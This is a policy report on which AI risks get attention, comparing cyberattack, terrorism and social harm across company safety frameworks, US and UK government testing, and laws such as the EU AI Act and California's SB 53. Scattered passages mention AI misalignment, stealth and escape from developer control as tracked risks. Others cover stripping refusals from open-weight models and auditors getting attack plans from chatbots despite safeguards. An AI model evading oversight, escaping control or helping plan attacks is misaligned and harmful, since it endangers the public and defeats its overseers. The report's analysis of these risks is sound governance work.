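# Which AI risks get attention: cyberattack, terrorism and social harm compared

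## Three framings of AI danger and how they overlap

Criminals and governments use AI models to break into computer systems, and extremists use them to make propaganda and sometimes to plan violence. AI can also do harm without an attacker. People may rely on chatbots for company or facts, employers may stop hiring beginners, and false text and video may become so cheap to produce that readers no longer trust genuine material. The companies, governments and research groups that work on AI safety have limited money, staff and political influence, so they have to choose which risks to test models for, write laws about and study.

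By late 2026, the choice of which AI risks to test for was in open dispute. US government scientists get early access to some companies' unreleased models to assess their risks, and Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the programme has grown to include those three developers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, argues in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) that such reviews in Western countries focus mainly on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and treat terrorism as "a secondary concern". It has a stake in this claim, because it made the criticism while launching its own test of 27 models and would like developers to build that work into their testing.

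Other specialists make similar criticisms. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, draws on interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. The defence analyst Ryan Brobst makes a narrower complaint in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). He says AI companies have hired people to keep their models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, but have done comparatively little about the guns and ordinary explosives that terrorists use to kill thousands of people every year. An essayist for War on the Rocks does not rank terrorism as the gravest AI risk but still thinks it gets too little attention. The essayist co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers and acknowledges the commercial interest.

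Some terrorism scholars doubt that there is much of a terrorism risk to neglect. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds only limited evidence that tools such as chatbots have made terrorists much more capable, rather than quicker at things they already did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts a milder threat than the pessimists fear.

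The complaint that social harm is neglected rests mostly on what experts have left out. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. They narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI ability and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly because a United Nations panel was taking up the broader concerns. The omission is partial, since they kept chapters on jobs and on human autonomy. The report has headings for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, but none for terrorism. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in a safety plan summarised in *Risk Areas*, list among the dangers AI companions that distort relationships and a gradual loss of human control over politics, but leave both to society at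 large as problems that developers cannot solve by technical means.

### The framings and the basic terms

The people in this dispute have different ideas of what AI danger is. Those who use the cybersecurity framing think chiefly about what models can do to computer systems. They want to know whether a model can find a flaw in a program and write working code to exploit it.

The counterterrorism framing treats AI danger chiefly as a matter of what AI lets violent groups and individuals do. In March, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked federal auditors how AI had changed the ability of "violent extremists and other illicit actors" to carry out terrorism. The committee specified the kinds of people it was concerned about but not a particular tool.

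In the social-harm framing, AI danger is mainly damage to public knowledge, trust, livelihoods, relationships or self-government. Much of this is slow social harm, which builds up from many small effects over years, with no single event to point to. Some of the damage is fast, such as when a faked recording of a candidate spreads the night before an election.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a largely Chinese panel, defines the frontier by ability alone, with no fixed figure for size or computing power. Companies that build frontier models publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which severe risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a set level, called a threshold. Some laws also contain thresholds.

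CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that some writers add explosives and write CBRNE. The addition matters because a tester who works from the shorter list has no reason to ask a model about car bombs.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with ordinary sources such as web search. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a public encyclopedia gives a would-be attacker no uplift, even if the paragraph looks alarming.

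The maker of an open-weight model publishes it as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Tech Against Terrorism notes that free tools can strip out such a model's refusals. A group can then run the model offline, where no company sees the conversation.

Attention is the effort on a risk that an observer can count: rules, tests, money, staff, papers, news coverage and public concern. Someone who complains that a risk is neglected is making a claim about the marginal value of effort, which is the harm that the next unit would avert, as well as about how little effort there is. Marginal value can be higher for a modest danger with an easy fix than for an enormous one that nobody knows how to reduce.

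### How the emphasis shifted

The present ranking of AI risks is fairly new. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018), written by 26 researchers, grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It divided malicious uses of AI into threats to digital, physical and political security and gave the three equal standing, with six or seven pages each. Digital security covered automated hacking and spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one victim. Physical security covered drones, autonomous weapons and terrorists who repurpose commercial AI products; in one invented scenario, a bomb inside a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. Political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

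Their main argument applied equally to all three domains, whether the target was a computer, a crowd or an election. An AI system can do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can copy it at will. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many victims crudely and reaching a few victims well, because a convincing spear-phishing message takes hours of research on one person. Automating the research weakens this tradeoff, so more people can attack, more often, and against targets that were previously not worth the effort.

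In 2018, Brundage and colleagues thought malicious use was neglected because researchers on AI and society had paid more attention to unintended harms such as biased algorithms. In 2026, researchers who study social harm make the opposite complaint. Brundage and colleagues also set aside indirect threats to security, including slow social harms such as mass unemployment, though they called these threats real and urgent.

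Political risks drew the most attention for a while, and in 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared machine-written falsehoods. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a "global priority", as Geudens (2026) recounts in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*. Governments that met that November at Bletchley Park in England singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as dangers of frontier AI, though their declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. Many critics never accepted the extinction story. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed it. Chin, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, complains that its proponents mostly describe it vaguely, without explaining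 the steps from present systems to disaster.

From 2025, governments turned towards security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and in June the American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name. By September, according to Chin, leading developers had agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on three subjects for testing: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced hacking, and models that act on their own. Of the three domains treated as equal in 2018, this list kept the digital one, reduced the physical one largely to CBRN, and left out the political one.

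### Why the headings cross

Whether that history amounts to neglect depends on how one sorts the harms, and the usual headings sort them badly because they use different criteria. Cyberattack is a means, terrorism is defined by actor and motive, disinformation is a means with a social effect, and slow social harm is defined by its pace. The categories therefore overlap: a terrorist can hack a power company, and a disinformation campaign can run for ten years.

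The claim that official reviews pass over terrorism is too strong. Casper and colleagues write in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that AI developers and the British and American government institutes already treat a major terrorist attack by AI-assisted hacking, germs or chemicals as a credible concern. A test of whether a model can help a novice make nerve gas is both a CBRN test and a counterterrorism test, since hardly anyone but a terrorist would want the help. The narrower complaint in Breaking Defense, about guns and ordinary bombs, still holds.

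The most thorough attempt to classify AI risks is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It compiles existing lists of AI risks, and its March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team found that people used the same word for different problems and also had several words for the same problem. "Privacy", for example, might refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from state surveillance. The average list mentioned 8 of the team's 24 kinds of risk, and none mentioned more than 20.

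The team classified the entries under two schemes. The first is based on cause and covers whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether this is on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. Each entry gets exactly one value for each of these questions, with "other" for unclear cases, so the totals add up. The second scheme classifies entries by type of hazard or harm, using seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and failures of AI systems themselves. Slattery and colleagues warn that these domains are not mutually exclusive.

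This second scheme covers the three framings unevenly. Hacking shares a single subdomain with weapons and mass harm, so readers cannot tell from a figure for that subdomain whether the experts behind it had malware or anthrax in mind. Terrorism has no subdomain, and extremism is named only as an example of toxic content that a chatbot might show its users, alongside hate speech and pornography. On a plain reading, at least eight subdomains in four domains concern social harm, including false information, loss of a shared reality, large-scale influence campaigns, overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, concentration of power, worse employment and the devaluing of human work. These counts reflect how the scheme divides the risks, and are not evidence that researchers are preoccupied with social harm or indifferent to terrorism. The team also did not record how likely or severe the risks are.

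Overlapping categories cause trouble even for people who use the scheme carefully. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains, and both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks" were among the five rated most severe. But the definition of "dangerous capabilities" already includes weapons development and offensive hacking, so treating the two ratings as separate evidence of concern about hacking would, at least partly, count the same concern twice.

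Other schemes divide the risks differently, usually because their makers have a different purpose. The DeepMind researchers group dangers by what would fix them, into misuse, misalignment (an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. An extremist and a criminal hacker both fall under misuse, since restricting access and monitoring conversations may stop either. The World Internet Conference panel has five classes and reserves one for slow effects on society, such as those on jobs and education. It reasons that these effects call for long monitoring and early adjustment, while a fast-spreading fraud calls for prompt containment.

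Chin suggests describing each risk along several dimensions at once instead of looking for the one right category. Chin's seven dimensions include intent, the mix of human and machine agency, and "order", which separates a direct effect, such as mass unemployment, from what follows it, such as political breakdown. Four simpler dimensions are enough to compare hacking, terrorism and social harm: means, actor, target and pace.

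### One plan against a power grid

Suppose a man from a violent extremist movement gets a chatbot to help him plan a blackout by shooting at a city's electrical substations. This would be an armed attack by means, with no hacking involved, terrorism by actor, and an attack on critical infrastructure by target. Its pace would be sudden, and most of the loss would be economic unless the power failed somewhere like a hospital.

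Real cases also get several labels. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, obtained two plans for attacking the power grid from commercial chatbots, one using a drone and one using firearms. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) classes the plans as economic harm, while Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) classes them as terrorism. The official who spoke to reporters about them runs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

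If the man used code that a model wrote for him, instead of his rifle, to attack the substations' control computers, the actor, target and pace would stay the same. But the case would also be a cyberattack, and it would appear in two sets of statistics.

A hypothetical year with five incidents shows how this affects totals. One extremist shoots at substations and another hacks a grid operator. A criminal gang hacks a hospital for ransom. An extremist group puts out AI-made false reports for months, until people in one region trust no local news. A foreign government does the same elsewhere. The table shows how many incidents fall under each heading in four ways of sorting them.

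| Way of sorting | Cyberattack | Terrorism | Disinformation | Slow social harm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By means first | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| By actor first | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| By pace first | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Every label that fits | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The counts for the same five incidents in the same year depend on whether each incident is counted under one framing or under every framing it fits. Terrorism accounts for one of the five under the first method and three under the second, while slow social harm rises from none to two. Under the second method, the counts for the three framings add up to nine because some incidents are counted more than once. Adding up financial losses this way causes the same problem. If the attack on the grid operator's computers cost 100 million dollars, that sum would be counted under both cyberattack and terrorism.

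### A rule against double counting

Counting each harm once, by the means used, avoids this overlap, and the actor, target and pace can be kept as labels on each entry. Hacking goes under cyberattack and false or manipulative content under disinformation, whoever is responsible. Physical violence by extremists goes under terrorism, whether they use a rifle or a pathogen. Slow social harm then covers damage with no attack or campaign behind it, such as lost skills or people spending less time together.

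This is the top row of the table, and its drawback is that it makes terrorism look as small as possible. Judging whether terrorists receive too little attention therefore also requires the total by actor, which is three in the imagined year. The two figures measure different things, so they can be shown side by side but not added together.

Some cases are hard to classify. Most definitions don't count killing strangers with no political aim as terrorism, but Tech Against Terrorism's tracker covers "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", so its totals are larger. Such killings are best listed separately so that readers can exclude them. The lasting effects of an attack are harder to place. A blackout may leave people distrustful of their government for years, and that loss of trust belongs under slow social harm only if the estimate of the attack's damage left it out.

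Attention has to be counted slightly differently, because one piece of effort can fully serve two purposes. The nerve-gas test protects against both a chemical weapon and the terrorist who would use it, so counting half of it toward each would understate both. Effort of this kind is better reported as a range. For counterterrorism, the low end excludes the shared tests and the high end includes them all. Any total across all risks should count each test only once.

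## What AI companies' safety frameworks cover

Attention to AI risks is easiest to count in safety frameworks, because each one lists the risks that the company has committed to watch for. The lists are short and similar, and they largely follow the three subjects that the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described as an emerging consensus: CBRN, hacking and models that act on their own.

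### How a framework works

A framework ties each listed risk to a threshold, a test and a required response. A typical example is the entry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on the risk that a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches High, the lower of two thresholds, when it gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in the field as a novice, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021.

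To test for this, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. The questions cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include how to fix problems in the laboratory. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can follow them with slower checks, such as laboratory studies. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject.

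A model above the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. If a model is above the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be strong enough. This came close to happening in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. This inconclusive result matters because OpenAI has in the past treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

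Some thresholds are numerical. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts its hacking tests with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and find a hidden string of text. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, with up to ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back the planned release until it has tested the model against harder, more realistic targets.

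### What five companies list

The table shows what five leading developers covered as of summer 2026. It draws on the Meta and OpenAI documents above and on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the table lists the two separately where they differ.

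| Risk | Anthropic (v3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (v2, April 2025; legal document, May 2026) | Google DeepMind (v3.1, April 2026) | Meta (v2, April 2026) | xAI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | No threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold | Three outcomes, one of them mass fraud | Listed, with tests but no published level |
| CBRN | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | All four | Chemical and biological | All four, no published level |
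| Terrorism as its own category | None | None | None | None | None |
| Persuasion or manipulation | None | Dropped from v2; "exploratory" in the legal document, with no levels | One exploratory threshold | None, apart from fraud | Listed, with no plan of its own |
| Loss of control | Misaligned AI; automated research | AI that improves itself; other parts under research | Automated research; stealth | Failure to test or monitor a model | Listed, with tests but no published level |
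| Slow social harm | None | None | None | None | None |

All five companies cover terrorism, but only through tests that also cover other risks. OpenAI describes the harm behind its High biology threshold as more frequent "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors", and Meta's scenarios include small cells of people with little or moderate skill. No company has a threshold for help with attacks using guns, vehicles or homemade explosives.

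OpenAI's two documents also set very different thresholds for how severe a harm must be. The 2025 framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2026 document lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in losses, from a single incident. A large truck bomb that someone planned with a chatbot's help could kill more than 50 people and so meet the newer threshold, but it fits none of the document's risk categories: hacking, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control.

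### How persuasion left one list and joined another

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. OpenAI planned to rate each risk before and after adding safeguards, and according to Fortune (2025) it had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI could therefore have held back a model for being too persuasive.

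In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its safety framework. It argued that many of persuasion's dangers need solutions across society, and cited its work on standards and state laws for marking where digital content comes from. It also had rules against using its products to manipulate political views and was already investigating influence operations. Finally, it said the framework covered only severe harms, as OpenAI defined them, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. Fortune found safety experts split over the revised framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

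Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan said it put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people, and promised more work on measuring the risk.

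The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Google DeepMind still calls its threshold exploratory, and it too expects defences in society to provide some of the protection. It considers manipulation a slower danger than some others, which is one of its reasons for not recommending costlier security for models that reach the threshold. The threshold also covers only changes of mind that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". It might not cover a propagandist's use of a model to write ten thousand fake news articles, because the people who read them never talk to the model.

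Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's safety framework and been added to xAI's. xAI's December 2025 framework had two main categories, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). Six months later it had four domains, including harmful manipulation, a term that xAI credits to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its 2026 document partly to comply with the same code. In that document, OpenAI says that it is at an early stage with this risk and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

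### Five criteria and four harms

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five criteria in the next table. It has said that it tracks hacking and does not track persuasion, but it has not said which criteria persuasion fails. The remaining verdicts are this report's own, based on applying OpenAI's wording to each case.

| Criterion | Hacking | Conventional bombing plot | Influence campaign | Growing dependence on chatbots |
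|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path from the model to severe harm | Pass | Pass for the attack itself | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Fail |
| Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Pass | Fail, for a single bomb | Fail | Possible pass |
| Net new: the same actor could not do it at that scale or cost with 2021 tools | Pass | Fail, in most cases | Doubtful | Possible pass |
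| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Fail |

Hacking fits the criteria very well. A tester can give a model a flawed program and see whether the model breaks in. A model that finds and exploits flaws by itself lets a small group do what once took a large team, and a successful attack on hospitals or banks does immediate damage.

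The bombing plot has an equally clear path to harm, and a tester could measure a model's help with explosives in much the same way as its help with germs. It fails on severity, because even a very large truck bomb kills hundreds of people at most. But OpenAI's definition does not require a single event, so if one model helped with many bombings, the total might reach the threshold. The plot would still have to count as net new. People were making bombs from manuals long before 2021, so it could qualify only if the model enabled someone who would otherwise have failed. OpenAI's wording allows for this because it covers new kinds of attacker as well as new kinds of attack.

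Influence campaigns cause severe harm only indirectly. False messages have to change beliefs, and those beliefs have to change what people do, before anyone dies or loses money. Researchers can measure how far a model's arguments shift opinions in an experiment, but the results are a poor guide to whether a campaign will lead to severe harm. The definition of severity also misses the harm that people fear most from such campaigns. It covers only deaths and economic damage, so it would exclude a stolen election that killed nobody and left the economy intact. State propagandists were running troll farms before 2021, so AI would change only their scale and cost. An influence campaign might better meet the last criterion, since a country may not be able to rerun an election even if it can correct a rumour.

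Growing dependence on chatbots is a less clear-cut case, because it could do enough harm to count as severe. If 500 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 comes to grave harm by relying on it, that is 5,000 people. The risk may also count as new, since no product in 2021 held long conversations as fluently. But a test before release cannot measure what a year of daily use does to someone, and the harm is neither sudden nor clearly permanent. Meta, whose four criteria partly inspired OpenAI's, acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria because the harms "unfold gradually" or are partly reversible. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other parts of the company.

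A slow harm could in principle qualify under the second half of the last criterion if someone showed that it couldn't be undone. OpenAI tracks AI that improves itself partly on this ground, calling the risk "potentially irremediable". No company has made the same argument about lost skills or weakened relationships.

A danger that fails the criteria is also not necessarily small. OpenAI took nuclear weapons off its tracked list in the same revision as persuasion, largely because nobody can fully study them without classified information. The criteria favour risks that a company can test for before a release, which is largely why the lists are similar.

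### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has assessed these documents in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

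The score for risk identification combined coverage of known risks, the search for unknown risks and the modelling of how a risk turns into harm. The median was only 16%. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tended to stick to set categories such as CBRN and hacking, and that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. A company that starts with a narrow list and has no process for adding to it is likely to keep neglecting the risks it left out.

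Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI scored zero on having a senior executive whose main job is risk, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These results are already out of date. Meta has since rewritten its framework, which now names a Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta also announced that the framework has a new section on loss of control. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have issued new versions of theirs too.

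SaferAI's percentages call for some caution, because its own staff helped devise the ideal it measured companies against and because the scores reflect whether a commitment is on paper, not whether the company keeps it. A low score for risk identification is good evidence that a company's framework says little about how it identifies risks, but weak evidence that the company does little to identify them.

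### The reply that other teams handle the rest

Companies respond that they address risks outside their safety frameworks in other ways. Anthropic says it deals with concerns other than catastrophe through its usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and its research on effects on society. OpenAI bans the use of its tools for political campaigning, looks for influence operations among its users and studies how its models affect emotional wellbeing. Companies can ban extremists' accounts and describe such cases in public threat reports. They can also include results on extremism or self-harm in a system card, the report published with a new model.

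This division of labour is reasonable for influence campaigns, because an investigator can spot fifty accounts pushing the same story, but a tester has no campaign to find before the model is released. Monitoring can also flag a conversation about bomb-making that no threshold covers. But the frameworks give these assurances without figures on how well the other measures work. The measures also work only when the company runs the model itself, so they cannot cover the open-weight releases that Meta's framework allows.

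The main difference is in what a company must do after a bad result. OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model rated High for biology until its safeguards are adequate. Google DeepMind's requires a formal review, including a written argument that the model is safe enough, before the first general release of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. None of the five frameworks sets such a requirement for a model found to make lonely users more dependent. Managers may still delay a release over that finding, though they are not obliged to, and Meta says its final decisions can take account of matters outside its framework. OpenAI's 2026 document rules out releasing a model with unacceptable risk in any of its four categories, but it sets no levels for manipulation, so it is hard to see what result would count as unacceptable.

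Companies have also weakened their commitments on the risks that do have thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic once committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone, and commits to delay only in certain cases, such as when it is clearly in the lead. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

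### What counting frameworks misses

Counting how many companies list a risk gives every listing equal weight. xAI names manipulation as one of its four main risks, but only the other three get a section on what the company does about them. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, the most heavily tested risk, but the company uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that go further than the policy. A count based on the policy alone would make Anthropic look indifferent to hacking.

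The companies' lists are also not independent of one another. OpenAI drew on Meta's criteria, and both xAI and OpenAI addressed manipulation in documents they wrote with the same European code in mind. Three of the five companies now list manipulation in some form, but these are not three separate judgments that the risk is severe. The lists also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) records four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July.

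The count leaves out developers without a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published frameworks. None of them is Chinese, although Chinese companies make widely used open-weight models. A framework also doesn't show how much work goes into each risk it lists. A company could list both hacking and manipulation but have fifty people testing for the first and one for the second.

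## What governments test for and what laws cover

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but governments also test frontier models and pass laws about them. In the United States, the main federal step of 2026 concerned only hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.

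### How the June 2026 order works

Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. The director consults the president's science adviser and officials responsible for cyber defence and the military.

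A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Public release may therefore come more than 30 days after the government first sees the model. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

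Under the order's wording, a model that can break into company networks but knows little biology could be a covered frontier model, while a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen but is poor at hacking could not.

The order's other instructions also concern computers. Agencies must strengthen the defences of federal networks, hire more security specialists and look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes. Prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. That priority does not cover fraud that involves no hacking, such as a scam call that uses a cloned voice. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, terrorism,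 disinformation or unemployment.

Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. BGR found only one other notable change, which gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations. Neither change affected which risks the government would test for.

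An essay in Just Security, an online legal journal, describes the benchmark as a possible foundation for a later mandatory review system. If Congress built on it without adding other tests, the government could hold back a model only for its hacking skills.

### What officials have done since June

The government soon went beyond voluntary access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to end public access to Mythos and its sister model Fable. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The restrictions on Anthropic did not last, and by November the company was selling a newer version of Fable to the public.

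The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a de facto licensing system. OpenAI says it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is good evidence that officials now influence release dates. The think tank also infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible but harder to establish.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes. The administration still did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or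 who the trusted partners were.

The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also refused to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite reaching an agreement with it in September after a lawsuit.

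This secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about the government's priorities. Officials may have added tests for biology or terrorism to the framework. The public text supports the narrower claim that hacking ability alone decides whether a model qualifies.

### The American and British testing institutes

A second American programme, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), prioritises biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since done the same.

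CAISI tests models before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. The three priorities cover chemical and biological terrorism but, like the companies' thresholds, leave out help with guns or ordinary explosives.

CAISI also does a little work on political influence, mainly on foreign models. When it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This tests for propaganda built into a model, but not for how useful an American model would be to someone running an influence campaign.

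Britain's AI Security Institute covers more than its name suggests. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

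The institute also continued to research social effects after its name changed. In 2025 its researchers ran large experiments on how well chatbots change political opinions, and surveyed how many people in Britain turn to AI for emotional support. The new remit therefore excluded only some social harms, chiefly discrimination. It is harder to know how the institute divides its staff and testing time among these topics.

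Testing before release is also voluntary in Britain. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues judge the government's role to be more firmly established there than under the American order.

### Which harms the legal definitions catch

Laws on frontier AI usually define severe risk first, and developers' duties apply only to harms that fit the definition. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act is binding and carries large penalties, and Levi and colleagues contrast it with the voluntary American approach.

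Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice for the European Commission in 2025 on how developers can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

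Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include harm to public mental health, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and radicalising content. The code always covers the four named risks, but it covers slow social harm and ordinary terrorism only if the developer decides that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or takes more than a billion dollars' worth of property. OpenAI's 2026 legal document uses similar figures. Under SB 53, the harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry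 out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

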